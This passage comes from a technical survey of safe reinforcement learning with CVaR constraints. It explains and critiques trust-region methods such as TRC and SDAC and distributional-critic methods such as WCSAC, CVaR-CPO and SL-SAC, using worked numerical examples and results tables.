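Because there is no multiplier, both updates maximize the same function, and the convergence result of Liu and colleagues allows the policy and the VaR network to use the same step size. The result guarantees only convergence to a stationary point. To address the problem that Zeng and Dixit solve with a bandit, Liu and colleagues train one model on many risk levels and let the user choose the level at run time. They report that, for models from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this approach performs about as well as training a separate model for each level.

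*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual limit on average harm with a stochastic dominance constraint, which requires the model's costs to be no worse than a reference model's at every percentile. Satisfying this constraint exactly would also keep the CVaR at or below the reference model's for every α. As in CPPO, the limit comes from another policy's performance, but here the reference stays fixed across epochs.

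Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use neither PPO nor RLHF, but their constraint is closer to the original CVaR limit than its name suggests. They fine-tune a model on ordinary examples while limiting how many safety examples get noticeably worse. For each safety example, let Z be the increase in the model's loss on the safe response. They want at most 5% of examples to have Z above 0.1. Since this count has no useful gradient, they require instead that

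average of max( 1 + 10(Z − 0.1), 0 ) ≤ 0.05

The expression inside the maximum is 10Z, so the condition is E[Z⁺] ≤ 0.005. Dividing by the tail share of 0.05 gives E[Z⁺]/0.05 ≤ 0.1, which is the Rockafellar–Uryasev constraint with ν fixed at 0 and β = 0.1. Any model that satisfies it has a CVaR of at most 0.1 at α = 0.95 on the safety examples. Fixing ν removes one of the three learned quantities but makes the constraint stricter whenever 0 is not the true VaR.

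Their algorithm also replaces the slowly learned multiplier by computing, at each step, the smallest correction to the fine-tuning gradient that keeps the constraint satisfied. Entesari and Fazlyab tested the algorithm on three open models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, using fine-tuning data in which half of the examples were harmful. They report that it consistently outperformed seven existing defences.

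## Trust-region methods with a CVaR constraint

A learned multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded its cost limit, and it can stay high after the policy has recovered. A trust-region method instead checks each update in advance against an estimate of the constrained cost after the step. CPO does this for the average cost, and *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) does it for the CVaR.

### Estimating the cost of a policy before running it

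To check a step in advance, the algorithm must estimate the new policy's cost from episodes that the current policy produced. Let μ be the current policy, μ′ the new one, and M the average constraint cost, E[J]. CPO's estimate is

M̂(μ′) = M(μ) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ μ′(a|x)/μ(a|x) · A_C(x, a) ]

Here A_C is the advantage for the constraint cost, so it is positive for actions that lead to more cost than usual. The probability ratio reweights the actions to match the new policy, but the states still come from the current one, so the estimate ignores that the new policy would visit slightly different states. Achiam and colleagues proved that the resulting error is at most a constant times the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, which is why the size of the step needs a limit.

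### CVaR from a mean and a variance

The CVaR depends on the total cost of whole episodes, so this estimate does not apply to it directly. Kim and Oh get around the problem by assuming that J has a Gaussian distribution. The CVaR then depends only on the mean M and on S = E[J²]:

CVaR = M + κ √(S − M²), where κ = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α)

The square root is the standard deviation of J, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The factor κ is 1.40 at α = 0.8 and 1.65 at α = 0.875, the level in most of their experiments. (They write 0.125, the tail share.)

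The formula does not use the point where the tail begins, so the VaR variable ν disappears. Every episode helps to estimate M and S, so the algorithm no longer depends on the few episodes in the tail. But the result is only as good as the Gaussian assumption. The ten costs from the earlier examples have a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 3.21, so the formula gives a CVaR of 7.6 at α = 0.8. Their true CVaR is 9, so the policy would appear to satisfy a limit of 8 that it actually violates.

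### A critic for the squared cost

TRC trains one critic for the expected future cost, V_C(x), and another for the expected square of the future cost, S_C(x). If a step costs D and the rest of the episode costs Z, the squared total is (D + γZ)² = D² + 2γDZ + γ²Z². The second critic therefore satisfies its own Bellman equation:

S_C(x) = E[ D² + 2γ D V_C(x′) + γ² S_C(x′) ]

For step costs of 2, 0 and 3 with γ = 1, the squared future cost is 9 before the last step, 9 before the second, and 4 + 2 × 2 × 3 + 9 = 25 before the first, which equals the squared total cost, (2 + 0 + 3)².

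The advantage for the squared cost, A_S, is the value after a particular action minus S_C(x). Kim and Oh estimate both advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which averages predictions that look different numbers of steps ahead. On the point-robot task, relying on one-step predictions gave the lowest score, while using full episodes gave a similar score but more violations.

The estimate of S for a new policy has the same form as the estimate of M:

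Ŝ(μ′) = S(μ) + 1/(1 − γ²) · E₂[ μ′(a|x)/μ(a|x) · A_S(x, a) ]

The average E₂ weights step k by γ²ᵏ instead of γᵏ.

### The bound and the update

Putting the two estimates into the Gaussian formula gives an estimated CVaR for the new policy. Kim and Oh prove that

CVaR(μ′) ≤ M̂ + κ √(Ŝ − M̂²) + K · Δ

where Δ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and K depends on the costs, the advantages and γ.

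The last term is far too large to use. With γ = 0.99, a cost limit of 0.025 per step corresponds to a discounted total of 2.5. If the policies differ by Δ = 0.022, which is roughly what a trust region of 0.001 allows, and the new policy's average cost advantage is at most 0.01 in any state, the mean alone contributes about 4.4 to the error term. This exceeds the whole limit, so the constraint would forbid almost every update. K also contains κ divided by the standard deviation of the new policy's cost, so the bound loosens without limit as that standard deviation approaches zero.

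TRC drops K · Δ and limits the step size instead. At each iteration it solves this problem:

maximise the estimated reward, subject to M̂ + κ √(Ŝ − M̂²) ≤ β and KL(μ, μ′) ≤ δ

KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The algorithm approximates the reward and the CVaR as linear in the parameters and the divergence as quadratic, then solves the simplified problem exactly. The solution still includes a multiplier, but the algorithm recomputes it at each update, so it does not lag behind changes in the policy.

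Suppose a policy has two parameters and may move a distance of at most 0.2. The reward rises only with the first parameter. The CVaR is 7.6 and its limit is 8. The CVaR rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and 4 per unit of the second, so moving 0.2 along the first parameter would bring it to 8.2. The solution moves about 0.195 along the first parameter and −0.046 along the second, which brings the CVaR to 8 and reduces the reward gain by less than 3%.

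If the CVaR were 9.5, no permitted step could meet the limit, because the steepest direction lowers the CVaR by 5 per unit of distance, or 1 per update. TRC then takes the step that lowers the estimated CVaR the most, regardless of the reward. Here that step is (−0.12, −0.16). The CVaR falls to 8.5, and the next update starts from there.

### An error that small steps do not remove

For the squared cost, the error term does not shrink faster than the change in CVaR as the steps get smaller, so dropping it can matter even when the steps are small. This is because the advantage A_S depends only on the cost after the current state, but an action's effect on J² also depends on the cost before it.

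In an example episode with two steps and no discounting, the first step always costs 1. At the second step, a risky action costs 1 and a safe one costs 0. The current policy takes the risky action with probability 0.10, and the algorithm considers raising that probability to 0.15.

| Quantity | Current policy | TRC's estimate for the new policy | True value for the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[J] | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
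| E[J²] | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| CVaR by the Gaussian formula, α = 0.875 | 1.59 | 1.42 | 1.74 |

The risky action raises J from 1 to 2, so J² rises by 3, while the squared cost from the second step onwards rises by only 1. Making the risky action more common therefore lowers the estimated CVaR, although it raises the true CVaR. With a limit of 1.5, the current policy is infeasible, and the recovery step would make the risky action even more common.

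Kim and Oh's theorem still holds, because K includes a term for this omission. But both that term and the change in CVaR are proportional to Δ, so a smaller trust region does not reduce the omission relative to the change in CVaR. The omitted amount is zero when the agent has incurred no cost so far, and the experiments used low limits, which may be why the method still works in them. Tracking the accumulated cost in the state, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* does, removes the error.

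### Costs that are not Gaussian

The bound also assumes that the Gaussian formula gives the true CVaR. For navigation, a more realistic distribution may have no cost in most episodes and a large cost after a collision. With a collision cost of 100 and α = 0.875, the values are:

| Share of episodes with a collision | Gaussian formula | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 8 |
| 5% | 41 | 40 |
| 12.5% | 67 | 100 |
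| 25% | 96 | 100 |

The formula is too strict when collisions are very rare and too lenient when they happen in roughly 5% to 27% of episodes. Replacing κ with √(α/(1 − α)) makes it safe for every distribution. At α = 0.875, this raises the multiplier from 1.65 to 2.65. The new version gives exactly 100 in the third row but is more conservative elsewhere.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) call the quantity a "mean-std" constraint in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*. They acknowledge that it is not a coherent risk measure and that it may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. Suppose one policy costs 10 in every episode, and another costs 10 in 80% of episodes and nothing in the rest. The second never costs more than the first, but at α = 0.875 the formula gives 10 for the first and 14.6 for the second, so a limit of 12 would allow the first and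 forbid the second.

### TRC's experiments

Kim and Oh tested TRC on Safety Gym's goal task with three robots: Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each episode has eight randomly placed hazards, and a smooth cost rises as the robot approaches one. Because Doggo is hard to train directly, they first trained a low-level controller to walk to a nearby target, and the safe agent then chose the targets. The CVaR methods used α = 0.875 and a limit of 0.025 per step. For CPO and TRPO-L (a trust-region method with a learned multiplier), Kim and Oh tried mean-cost limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 and reported the best result.

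The score is the total reward divided by one plus the number of hazard violations. For each robot, the table gives the score and then the violations per step, with their CVaR in brackets, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Point: score | Point: violations | Car: score | Car: violations | Doggo: score | Doggo: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 | 0.003 (0.017) | 15.6 | 0.002 (0.016) | 11.1 | 0.004 (0.019) |
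| CPO | 8.3 | 0.020 (0.058) | 12.9 | 0.011 (0.041) | 6.0 | 0.021 (0.056) |
| WCSAC | −0.2 | 0.016 (0.167) | 5.6 | 0.003 (0.067) | 10.5 | 0.001 (0.009) |
| TRPO-L | 6.1 | 0.022 (0.060) | 4.2 | 0.023 (0.102) | – | – |
| Chow and colleagues' policy gradient | 0.0 | 0.026 (0.158) | −0.4 | 0.024 (0.135) | – | – |
| CPPO | −1.7 | 0.019 (0.124) | −1.2 | 0.006 (0.052) | – | – |

The two methods that estimate the CVaR from sampled episodes learned almost nothing useful. Kim and Oh attribute this to the noise in that estimate and to the multiplier. Like TRC, WCSAC assumes Gaussian costs, but it uses a multiplier, and it did well only on Doggo. Kim and Oh suggest that early violations drove its multiplier so high that the policy became too cautious on the other tasks. The comparison supports the trust region, although WCSAC and TRC differ in other ways.

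TRC's CVaRs are all below the limit of 0.025, but Kim and Oh calculated them with the same Gaussian formula, so they don't test the Gaussian assumption. That assumption seems wrong. On the Point task, the reported values imply a standard deviation of about 0.0085, nearly three times the mean, and a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation would put 36% of episodes below zero violations, which is impossible. With the distribution-free factor of 2.65, the CVaR could be as high as about 0.026 for Point and 0.028 for Doggo, slightly above the limit.

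#### The Jackal robot and the 1.93-fold improvement

Kim and Oh also trained policies in simulation for the Jackal, a wheeled robot made by Clearpath, and ran them on the real robot without further training. Hitting an obstacle ended a training episode and added a cost equal to the number of remaining steps, so collisions produced a very long tail. The robot could not drive backwards because its laser scanner covers only 270 degrees. Each method ran for ten real episodes:

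| Method | Total reward | Violations per step (CVaR) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.5 | 0.004 (0.024) | 0 of 10 |
| CPO | 3.2 | 0.276 (0.704) | 4 of 10 |
| WCSAC | −0.6 | 0.000 (0.000) | 0 of 10 |

TRC was the only method that earned a substantial reward without a collision, though ten episodes are too few to show that collisions are rare.

The abstract reports that TRC improves performance by 1.93 times. This figure is the average of four ratios between TRC and the second-best method, which are 1.55 for Point, 1.21 for Car, 1.06 for Doggo and 3.91 for Jackal. The first three compare scores, which penalise violations. The Jackal ratio matches the total rewards in the table, 12.5/3.2, so the average appears to mix two measures. Without Jackal, the average is 1.27. Neither average measures the reduction in CVaR or the number of violations avoided.

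### Reusing old data

TRC discards its data after each update. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) extends it to learn from a replay buffer, which stores steps taken by earlier policies. In their test, treating this data as if it came from the current policy led to more violations.

Their version computes M(μ) and S(μ) from fresh episodes and uses the buffer only for the advantage terms. If b is the older policy that took an action, the ratio becomes μ′(a|x)/b(a|x):

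M̂(μ′) = M(μ) + 1/(1 − γ) · E_b[ μ′(a|x)/b(a|x) · A_C(x, a) ]

The ratio corrects the action probabilities but not the mix of states, which still comes from b. The current policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so if μ′ equals μ, the second term is zero whatever states the buffer holds. A wrong mix of states therefore causes an error only to the extent that μ′ differs from μ, and this error is at most a constant times the product of the distance from b to μ′ and the distance from μ to μ′.

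The trust region also shrinks as the data becomes less representative. If k is the divergence between b and μ, the permitted step is

KL(μ, μ′) ≤ δ + k/2 − √( k(δ + k/4) )

With δ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.001 when k is zero, 0.00038 when k is 0.001, and 0.00008 when k is 0.01. A policy that has moved far from its stored data can therefore barely change until newer data arrives.

Kim and Oh claim that the same product of distances bounds the error in E[J²], but the two-step example is a counterexample. With discounting, the error in that example is 2γ times the change in the probability of the risky action, even when all the data is fresh. For a small enough step, this error exceeds any bound proportional to the square of the change.

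#### Results of the off-policy version

Kim and Oh's experiments added two MuJoCo tasks: HalfCheetah, with a cost for tilting its torso too far, and Walker2d, with a cost for letting its centre of mass drop too low. They updated the policy every 1,000 steps, usually from 5,000 stored steps. They ran the method at α = 0.875 and at α = 0, where the CVaR equals the mean, so the two versions differ only in the constraint.

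The mean and CVaR versions both had the highest scores and the fewest total violations on every task. The CVaR version had fewer violations than the mean version on HalfCheetah, Point and Car and about the same number on Walker2d and Doggo, but it scored lower on HalfCheetah. On the real Jackal robot, the CVaR version and the original TRC had no violations or failures in ten episodes, while CPO had at least one failure. WCSAC and CPPO were not tested on the real robot because their policies stayed at the starting position in simulation.

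The batch size had the largest effect on safety. On the Point task, increasing it from 2,000 to 10,000 stored steps cut total violations during training from 85,211 to 27,951 and lowered the reward from 17.1 to 14.6. Kim and Oh also state that collecting more steps between updates reduces total violations, but in their results violations rose from 42,945 at 500 steps to 45,238 at 1,000, then fell to 39,407 at 2,000.

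### Several constraints at once

A robot may have to keep its balance, avoid collisions and save energy at the same time. If a policy breaks several limits, lowering one cost at a time is slow and may raise another. Kim and colleagues address this with the safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), which extends off-policy TRC. When no step inside the trust region meets all the limits, SDAC solves

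minimise ½ gᵀHg, subject to bₖᵀg + cₖ ≤ 0 for every constraint k

Here g is the change in the policy parameters, H measures how strongly a change affects the action probabilities, and bₖ is the gradient of the kth constraint. The number cₖ is how much that constraint must fall to be below its limit by a safety margin. Kim and colleagues recommend a large margin and set it to the smallest of the limits. If a constraint is already below its limit by more than the margin, cₖ is negative and the constraint may rise a little. SDAC caps cₖ at the largest reduction that one trust-region step could achieve for that constraint alone, so a constraint with large gradients does not dominate the others. If the step is too long, SDAC shortens it to fit the trust region.

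Kim and colleagues prove that these steps reach a policy within all the limits in finite time. The proof assumes that the constraints are convex in the policy parameters, which is generally false for neural networks.

SDAC also replaces the two cost critics with a distributional critic, which represents future cost by its values at 25 evenly spaced percentiles. The critic's training targets combine predictions over many steps, which reduces bias. The critic could supply a CVaR directly, but SDAC uses it only to calculate the mean and mean square of future cost, then applies the same Gaussian formula. Kim and colleagues considered an auxiliary variable like ν, but earlier experiments with TRC had suggested that it makes training unstable.

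#### Results in navigation and walking

SDAC at α = 0.75 met the cost limit on all four Safety Gym tasks tested, in which the Point and Car robots reach goals or press buttons. It had on average 1.78 times fewer total violations than the second-best method, and its rewards ranked in the middle or higher. With a limit on the mean cost, SDAC exceeded the limit on the Car button task. Raising α to 0.75 brought it within the limit and also gave the highest reward on that task.

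The locomotion tests simulated the four-legged Mini-Cheetah and Laikago and the two-legged Cassie. The three constraints limited body tilt, kept the centre of mass high enough and matched the feet to a set stepping rhythm. SDAC had the highest rewards and the fewest violations on all three robots, and it needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the second-best method to satisfy all constraints, a figure unrelated to TRC's 1.93. Every method limited only average costs, so the results support the recovery step but not the CVaR constraint.

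Training SDAC on the Point goal task took about 8 hours, compared with 4.9 for off-policy TRC, 2.6 for CPO and 19 for WCSAC. The computation needed for the recovery step grows with the square of the number of constraints, which matters little with three.

### Trust-region work in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods try to drop the Gaussian assumption. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fitted both a Gaussian and a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for rare large values, to simulated episode costs. The Pareto distribution matched the tail better. Their constraint limits a high percentile instead of the CVaR:

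M̂(μ′) + q ≤ β

The algorithm computes the margin q from a tail fitted to recent episodes and holds it fixed during the update, so each update limits the mean cost to β − q. It accounts for the new policy's effect on the tail only when it refits q. Gao and colleagues also start the tail at the mean cost, although the theory behind the Pareto model applies to very high thresholds.

*Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025), a paper on financial hedging, bounds the CVaR after a trust-region step without assuming a Gaussian distribution. If the divergence is at most δ in every state, the error is at most C√δ plus a smaller remainder, where C depends on the episode length and on the size and smoothness of the losses. A step of divergence δ changes the action probabilities by about √δ, so the error can be as large as the improvement, as with TRC. The bound also requires losses to change smoothly with states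 and actions, which rules out a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 in a collision.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* compared six baselines and a new method on ten simulated navigation scenarios. One baseline, CVaR-CPO, learns the cost distribution without assuming it is Gaussian. It reached the goal in 76% of runs and collided in 24%. WCSAC, which uses a Gaussian critic, reached the goal in 88% of runs, and the new method, which uses a multiplier and a replay buffer, reached it in 98.3%. The baselines did not include TRC.

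## Critics that learn the distribution of cost

TRC estimates the CVaR from the mean and mean square of an episode's total cost. A distributional critic instead predicts the whole distribution of future cost from each state, and the algorithm computes the CVaR from that prediction. At α = 0.8, for example, it averages the top fifth of the predicted distribution, so it does not need a separate ν updated by gradient steps as the policy changes. The critic also learns from every step, including steps in episodes whose cost is far below the tail.

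### Cost from a state and cost of an episode

A critic that learns the distribution of cost gives the CVaR of the remaining cost from a given state and action, which is not the same as the CVaR of the episode's total cost J. Limiting either one can still leave the other too high.

In one task, a robot drifts into a corner in 5% of episodes and can leave only by crossing hazards, at a cost of 20. The other episodes have zero cost. The worst fifth of episodes therefore has an average cost of 0.05 × 20/0.2 = 5, which is within the episode limit, but the CVaR computed from the corner is 20.

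In another task, every episode lasts one step and starts in one of two equally likely layouts. The first layout gives a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and no cost otherwise. The second always gives a cost of 5. The CVaR from either layout is 5. Over all episodes, 5% have a cost of 10 and 50% have a cost of 5, so the worst fifth has an average cost of (0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 5)/0.2 = 6.25, which is above the limit. The two CVaRs cannot differ if every episode starts in the same state, because the cost from that state onward is J itself.

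In practice, most of these algorithms do not enforce a limit at every state. They use a single λ and compare the limit with the CVaR averaged over many visited states. If each step of a ten-step episode costs 1, the total is 10, but the remaining cost falls from 10 to 1 during the episode and averages 5.5. This average meets a limit of 6, although the total exceeds it.

### WCSAC and its Gaussian critic

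Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, added a CVaR constraint to soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer and earns a bonus for keeping its actions random. Their safety critic consists of two networks that take the state and action as input. One predicts the mean Q of the future cost and the other its variance V. Treating the future cost as Gaussian gives the formula that TRC later used for whole episodes:

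CVaR = Q + κ√V

The variance network has its own Bellman equation, where D is the cost of the step and a prime marks the next state and action:

V = E[ D² + 2γDQ′ + γ²(V′ + Q′²) ] − Q²

The loss is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the predicted Gaussian and the target one. For a single cost, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A predicted variance of 9 against a target of 25 contributes (5 − 3)² = 4.

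The policy maximises the predicted reward plus the randomness bonus, minus λ times the CVaR. The multiplier λ rises when the average CVaR over a batch of stored states and current actions is above the limit and falls when it is below.

The formal definition of safety in *WCSAC* requires the limit to hold at every step, but the λ update enforces only this average. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, justify enforcing the average for strong discounting or very long episodes, when any visited state can serve as a starting state. They say it also works well without these conditions. They usually give λ a higher learning rate than the other quantities, because a slow multiplier does not make the policy safe quickly enough. Chow and colleagues' convergence proof instead requires λ to be updated the slowest.

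The 2021 experiments used two Safety Gym tasks. In the simpler one, a point robot starts at a random position and must reach a fixed goal near a fixed hazard. Yang and colleagues trained each method for three million steps with a cost limit of 15, then ran 100 test episodes for each of three seeds. SAC-Lagrangian is SAC with a learned multiplier on the average cost.

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.9 | Mean reward |
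|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Each version of WCSAC met the limit at the confidence level it was trained at, but only the version trained at α = 0.9 kept the cost of the worst tenth of episodes below 15. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on average, but the cost of its worst tenth was more than nine times the limit. The table pools the three seeds, so the 30 episodes in that tenth could all come from one bad training run.

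The costs were far from Gaussian. For WCSAC at α = 0.9, the worst tenth of episodes accounted for essentially all of the average cost of 1.4, so about nine in ten episodes had zero cost. If every episode in the worst tenth had a cost of 14.3, the CVaR over that tenth would also be 14.3, but the Gaussian formula gives only 9.0.

### A critic that learns percentiles

The 2022 version replaces the two networks with an implicit quantile network. This network takes the state, the action and a number τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the level that the future cost stays at or below with probability τ. To estimate the CVaR, the algorithm draws several values of τ at random between α and 1 and averages the outputs.

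The network learns from the difference between a target and its prediction:

δ = D + γ Z(x′, a′; τ′) − Z(x, a; τ)

Here Z is the predicted percentile, and τ′ is a second random draw. The loss weights the size of δ by τ if the prediction was too low and by 1 − τ if it was too high. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate, so the output settles at the value that 90% of outcomes fall below. The original ν update balances errors in the same way, but for one percentile of one distribution, while the network learns every percentile for every state and action.

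The loss is quadratic for small errors, which makes training smoother but biases the percentiles. Yang and colleagues leave the size of this bias in the tail to future work.

### Where the Gaussian critic breaks down

Yang and colleagues tested both critics on a toy problem in which a spy chooses a risk level between 0 and 1 for each mission. Taking more risk yields more information (the reward) but leaves more traces (the cost). In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to Gaussian. In the other, spies whose average reward over the first five missions is 0.15 or less retire early, which splits the costs into two groups. The limits were 25 and 15, and each final policy ran for 10,000 test episodes.

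With the near-Gaussian costs, both critics kept the CVaR below the limit, though the Gaussian critic kept it lower than necessary at high confidence levels. With the split costs, the quantile critic met the limit at every level tested, but the Gaussian critic met it only up to about α = 0.3 and exceeded it by more as α rose.

Yang and colleagues attribute the violations to the shape of the distribution, but the published rules make that doubtful. Even a spy who takes no risk passes the check after five missions about 78% of the time, and riskier spies pass more often, so most episodes belong to the high-cost group. If one spy in five retires with almost no cost and the rest have a cost of about 15, the Gaussian formula at α = 0.9 gives 12 + 1.755 × 6 = 22.5, while the true CVaR is 15. An agent that relied on the formula would therefore be too cautious. Errors in the variance network or the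 averaging over stored states may have caused the violations instead.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* gives clearer evidence of underestimation on two tasks with a limit on J, one with a four-legged robot that has a limited battery and one with a point robot that must avoid hazards. After training, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost on the battery task and 5.0 on the point task. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would exceed the limit in about one episode in a billion on the battery task and one in ten million on the point task. The actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively.

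A Gaussian CVaR constraint at α = 0.98 accepts any policy whose mean cost is at least 2.42 standard deviations below the limit. Both policies would therefore have met it by a wide margin, and could have taken far more risk without violating it. This comparison is in the far tail, though, and the Gaussian formula's error is much smaller at moderate confidence levels.

Learning more than two moments helps only if the algorithm uses them, and the SDAC algorithm of Kim and colleagues does not.

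### CVaR-CPO

CVaR-CPO, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, combines a quantile critic with the augmented state of the original actor-critic. The critic can therefore account for the cost already incurred, but the algorithm again needs a starting value for the allowance, and so an estimate of the VaR. The method collects new episodes for each update, as PPO does, and sets λ from the critic's cost estimate at the start of the episode.

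Ordinary quantile networks can make contradictory predictions, such as a 90th percentile below the 80th. CVaR-CPO uses a network whose percentiles cannot cross. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* uses the same kind of network and describes its construction. The network outputs positive shares that add up to 1, a positive scale k and an offset d. Each percentile is d plus k times the running total of the shares, so the percentiles always increase. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with k = 10 and d = −2 give percentiles of 3, 6 and 8.

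*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* used CVaR-CPO and CPPO as baselines at α = 0.98, with 30 seeds per task. The third task is a small grid with icy tiles that each add a cost of 1. If a policy's CVaR is within the limit, its cost exceeds that limit in at most 2% of episodes, so the table shows how often each method exceeded the limit in the second half of training.

| Task | CPPO: episodes over the limit | CPPO: seeds within 2% | CVaR-CPO: episodes over the limit | CVaR-CPO: seeds within 2% |
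|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 4.8% | 3% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Point robot | 4.5% | 47% | 1.5% | 87% |
| Icy grid | 35.4% | 0% | 2.0% | 53% |

CVaR-CPO exceeded the limit less often than CPPO on every task, which fits the idea that a critic uses tail data better than whole-episode estimates do. But on the battery task all 30 seeds exceeded the limit too often, so their CVaR was too high for at least part of that period. The critic also does not remove the shortage of tail data. On the icy grid, CVaR-CPO's constraint estimate and its gradient became noisier relative to their size as the tail share shrank.

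### Setting the multiplier from real episodes

An algorithm that sets λ from its critic has no independent check on that critic. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the violations continue. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, make this criticism of WCSAC. Their method, SL-SAC, keeps WCSAC's quantile critic for training the policy but sets λ from a sliding window of recent episode costs:

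λ ← max( 0, λ + ζ ( CVaR of the recent episode costs − β ) )

The multiplier thus depends on the total cost of whole episodes, while the policy update still depends on the cost predicted from individual states. If the critic predicts half the true CVaR everywhere, λ can settle at twice the value and produce the same penalty. But if the critic misses a hazard entirely, the penalty's gradient won't steer the policy away from it, however large λ becomes.

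SL-SAC updates λ after every environment step, although the window changes only when an episode ends. In a 1,000-step episode, it therefore updates λ 1,000 times based on the same violation. Keswani and colleagues hold λ fixed for the first 100,000 steps of training.

SL-SAC's other main change is to train three pairs of reward critics and add random noise to their updates, which keeps the networks different from one another and helps them escape poor solutions. The same noise made the cost critic's percentiles unstable, so that critic uses a standard optimiser.

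#### How large the critic's error can be

Keswani and colleagues bound the error in the CVaR by

δ_q / √(1 − α)

where δ_q is the root mean squared error of the critic's percentiles. The bound is 1.4δ_q at α = 0.5 and 4.5δ_q at α = 0.95. The factor grows because the error may be concentrated in the tail, where an average over all percentiles hides it.

Subtracting this amount from the limit would guarantee safety, but δ_q is unknown because it depends on the true distribution. Keswani and colleagues use the unadjusted limit and argue that the critic's training loss quickly becomes small. That is weak evidence, because the training targets come partly from the critic's own predictions. The loss can be small when the predictions are consistent with each other but still inaccurate.

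They also bound the probability of exceeding the limit when the CVaR constraint holds and the cost has a standard heavy or exponential tail. For an exponential tail, the printed bound is (1 − ε)/e. ε is defined earlier as the tail share, but the proof uses it as the confidence level. For the worst 5% of episodes, the correct bound is 0.05/e, or about 1.8%, while reading ε as the tail share would give 35%. The two readings agree at 0.5, the level in the main experiments.

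#### Results on ten tasks

The experiments used ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and α = 0.5. Of the five off-policy baselines, WCSAC also used a quantile critic, and the other four limit the average cost. Keswani and colleagues ran five seeds per method and 30 test episodes per seed.

| Task | WCSAC: reward | WCSAC: mean cost | SL-SAC: reward | SL-SAC: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
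| Ant velocity | 2,846 | 10.6 | 3,104 | 3.6 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 2,814 | 0.0 | 2,828 | 0.0 |
| Walker2d velocity | 2,705 | 29.1 | 3,004 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer velocity | 18.2 | 16.3 | 13.1 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid velocity | 2,995 | 7.2 | 5,184 | 0.0 |
| Hopper velocity | 1,040 | 15.4 | 1,293 | 12.5 |
| Car circle | 17.0 | 15.8 | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| Car goal | 10.3 | 6.8 | 22.2 | 10.1 |
| Point circle | 36.4 | 10.7 | 46.7 | 19.2 |
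| Point goal | 5.5 | 3.2 | 11.0 | 16.9 |

SL-SAC earned more reward than WCSAC on nine tasks and had the lowest or joint lowest cost of the six methods on seven. On four navigation tasks, a baseline with an average-cost limit earned more reward than SL-SAC while keeping its mean cost under 25.

Keswani and colleagues report only mean costs, although the constraint limits the CVaR. Since costs are never negative, the average over the worst half of episodes is at most twice the overall average. A mean of 12.5 or less therefore guarantees that the CVaR over the episodes from all seeds is within the limit. By this test, SL-SAC met its constraint on seven tasks. Its mean cost on Hopper was just above 12.5, so the test is inconclusive there, as it is on the two point-robot tasks.

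The comparison does not show that the new λ rule caused the improvement, because the two methods also use different reward critics and none of the ablations changes only the λ rule. SL-SAC still did well with a single pair of reward critics, but those critics kept the added noise.

Keswani and colleagues also tested SL-SAC on MetaDrive, a driving simulator with random roads and traffic. Each collision or departure from the road had a cost of 1, and the limit was 0.1. No method met the limit. SL-SAC and WCSAC did best, and SL-SAC settled at the lower cost of the two.

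### The navigation method with a check after training

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* introduces VIA, which adapts CVaR-CPO to a replay buffer. It keeps the allowance in the state and the percentiles that cannot cross, and it trains the policy with TD3, an off-policy method with two reward critics. Like SL-SAC, it does not rely on the cost critic to set λ, because that critic learns from the data of older policies. It updates two quantities from the latest episodes:

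ν ← ν + ζ_ν ( share of episodes costing at least ν − (1 − α) )

λ ← λ + ζ_λ ( ν + average episode cost − β ), kept between 0 and a ceiling

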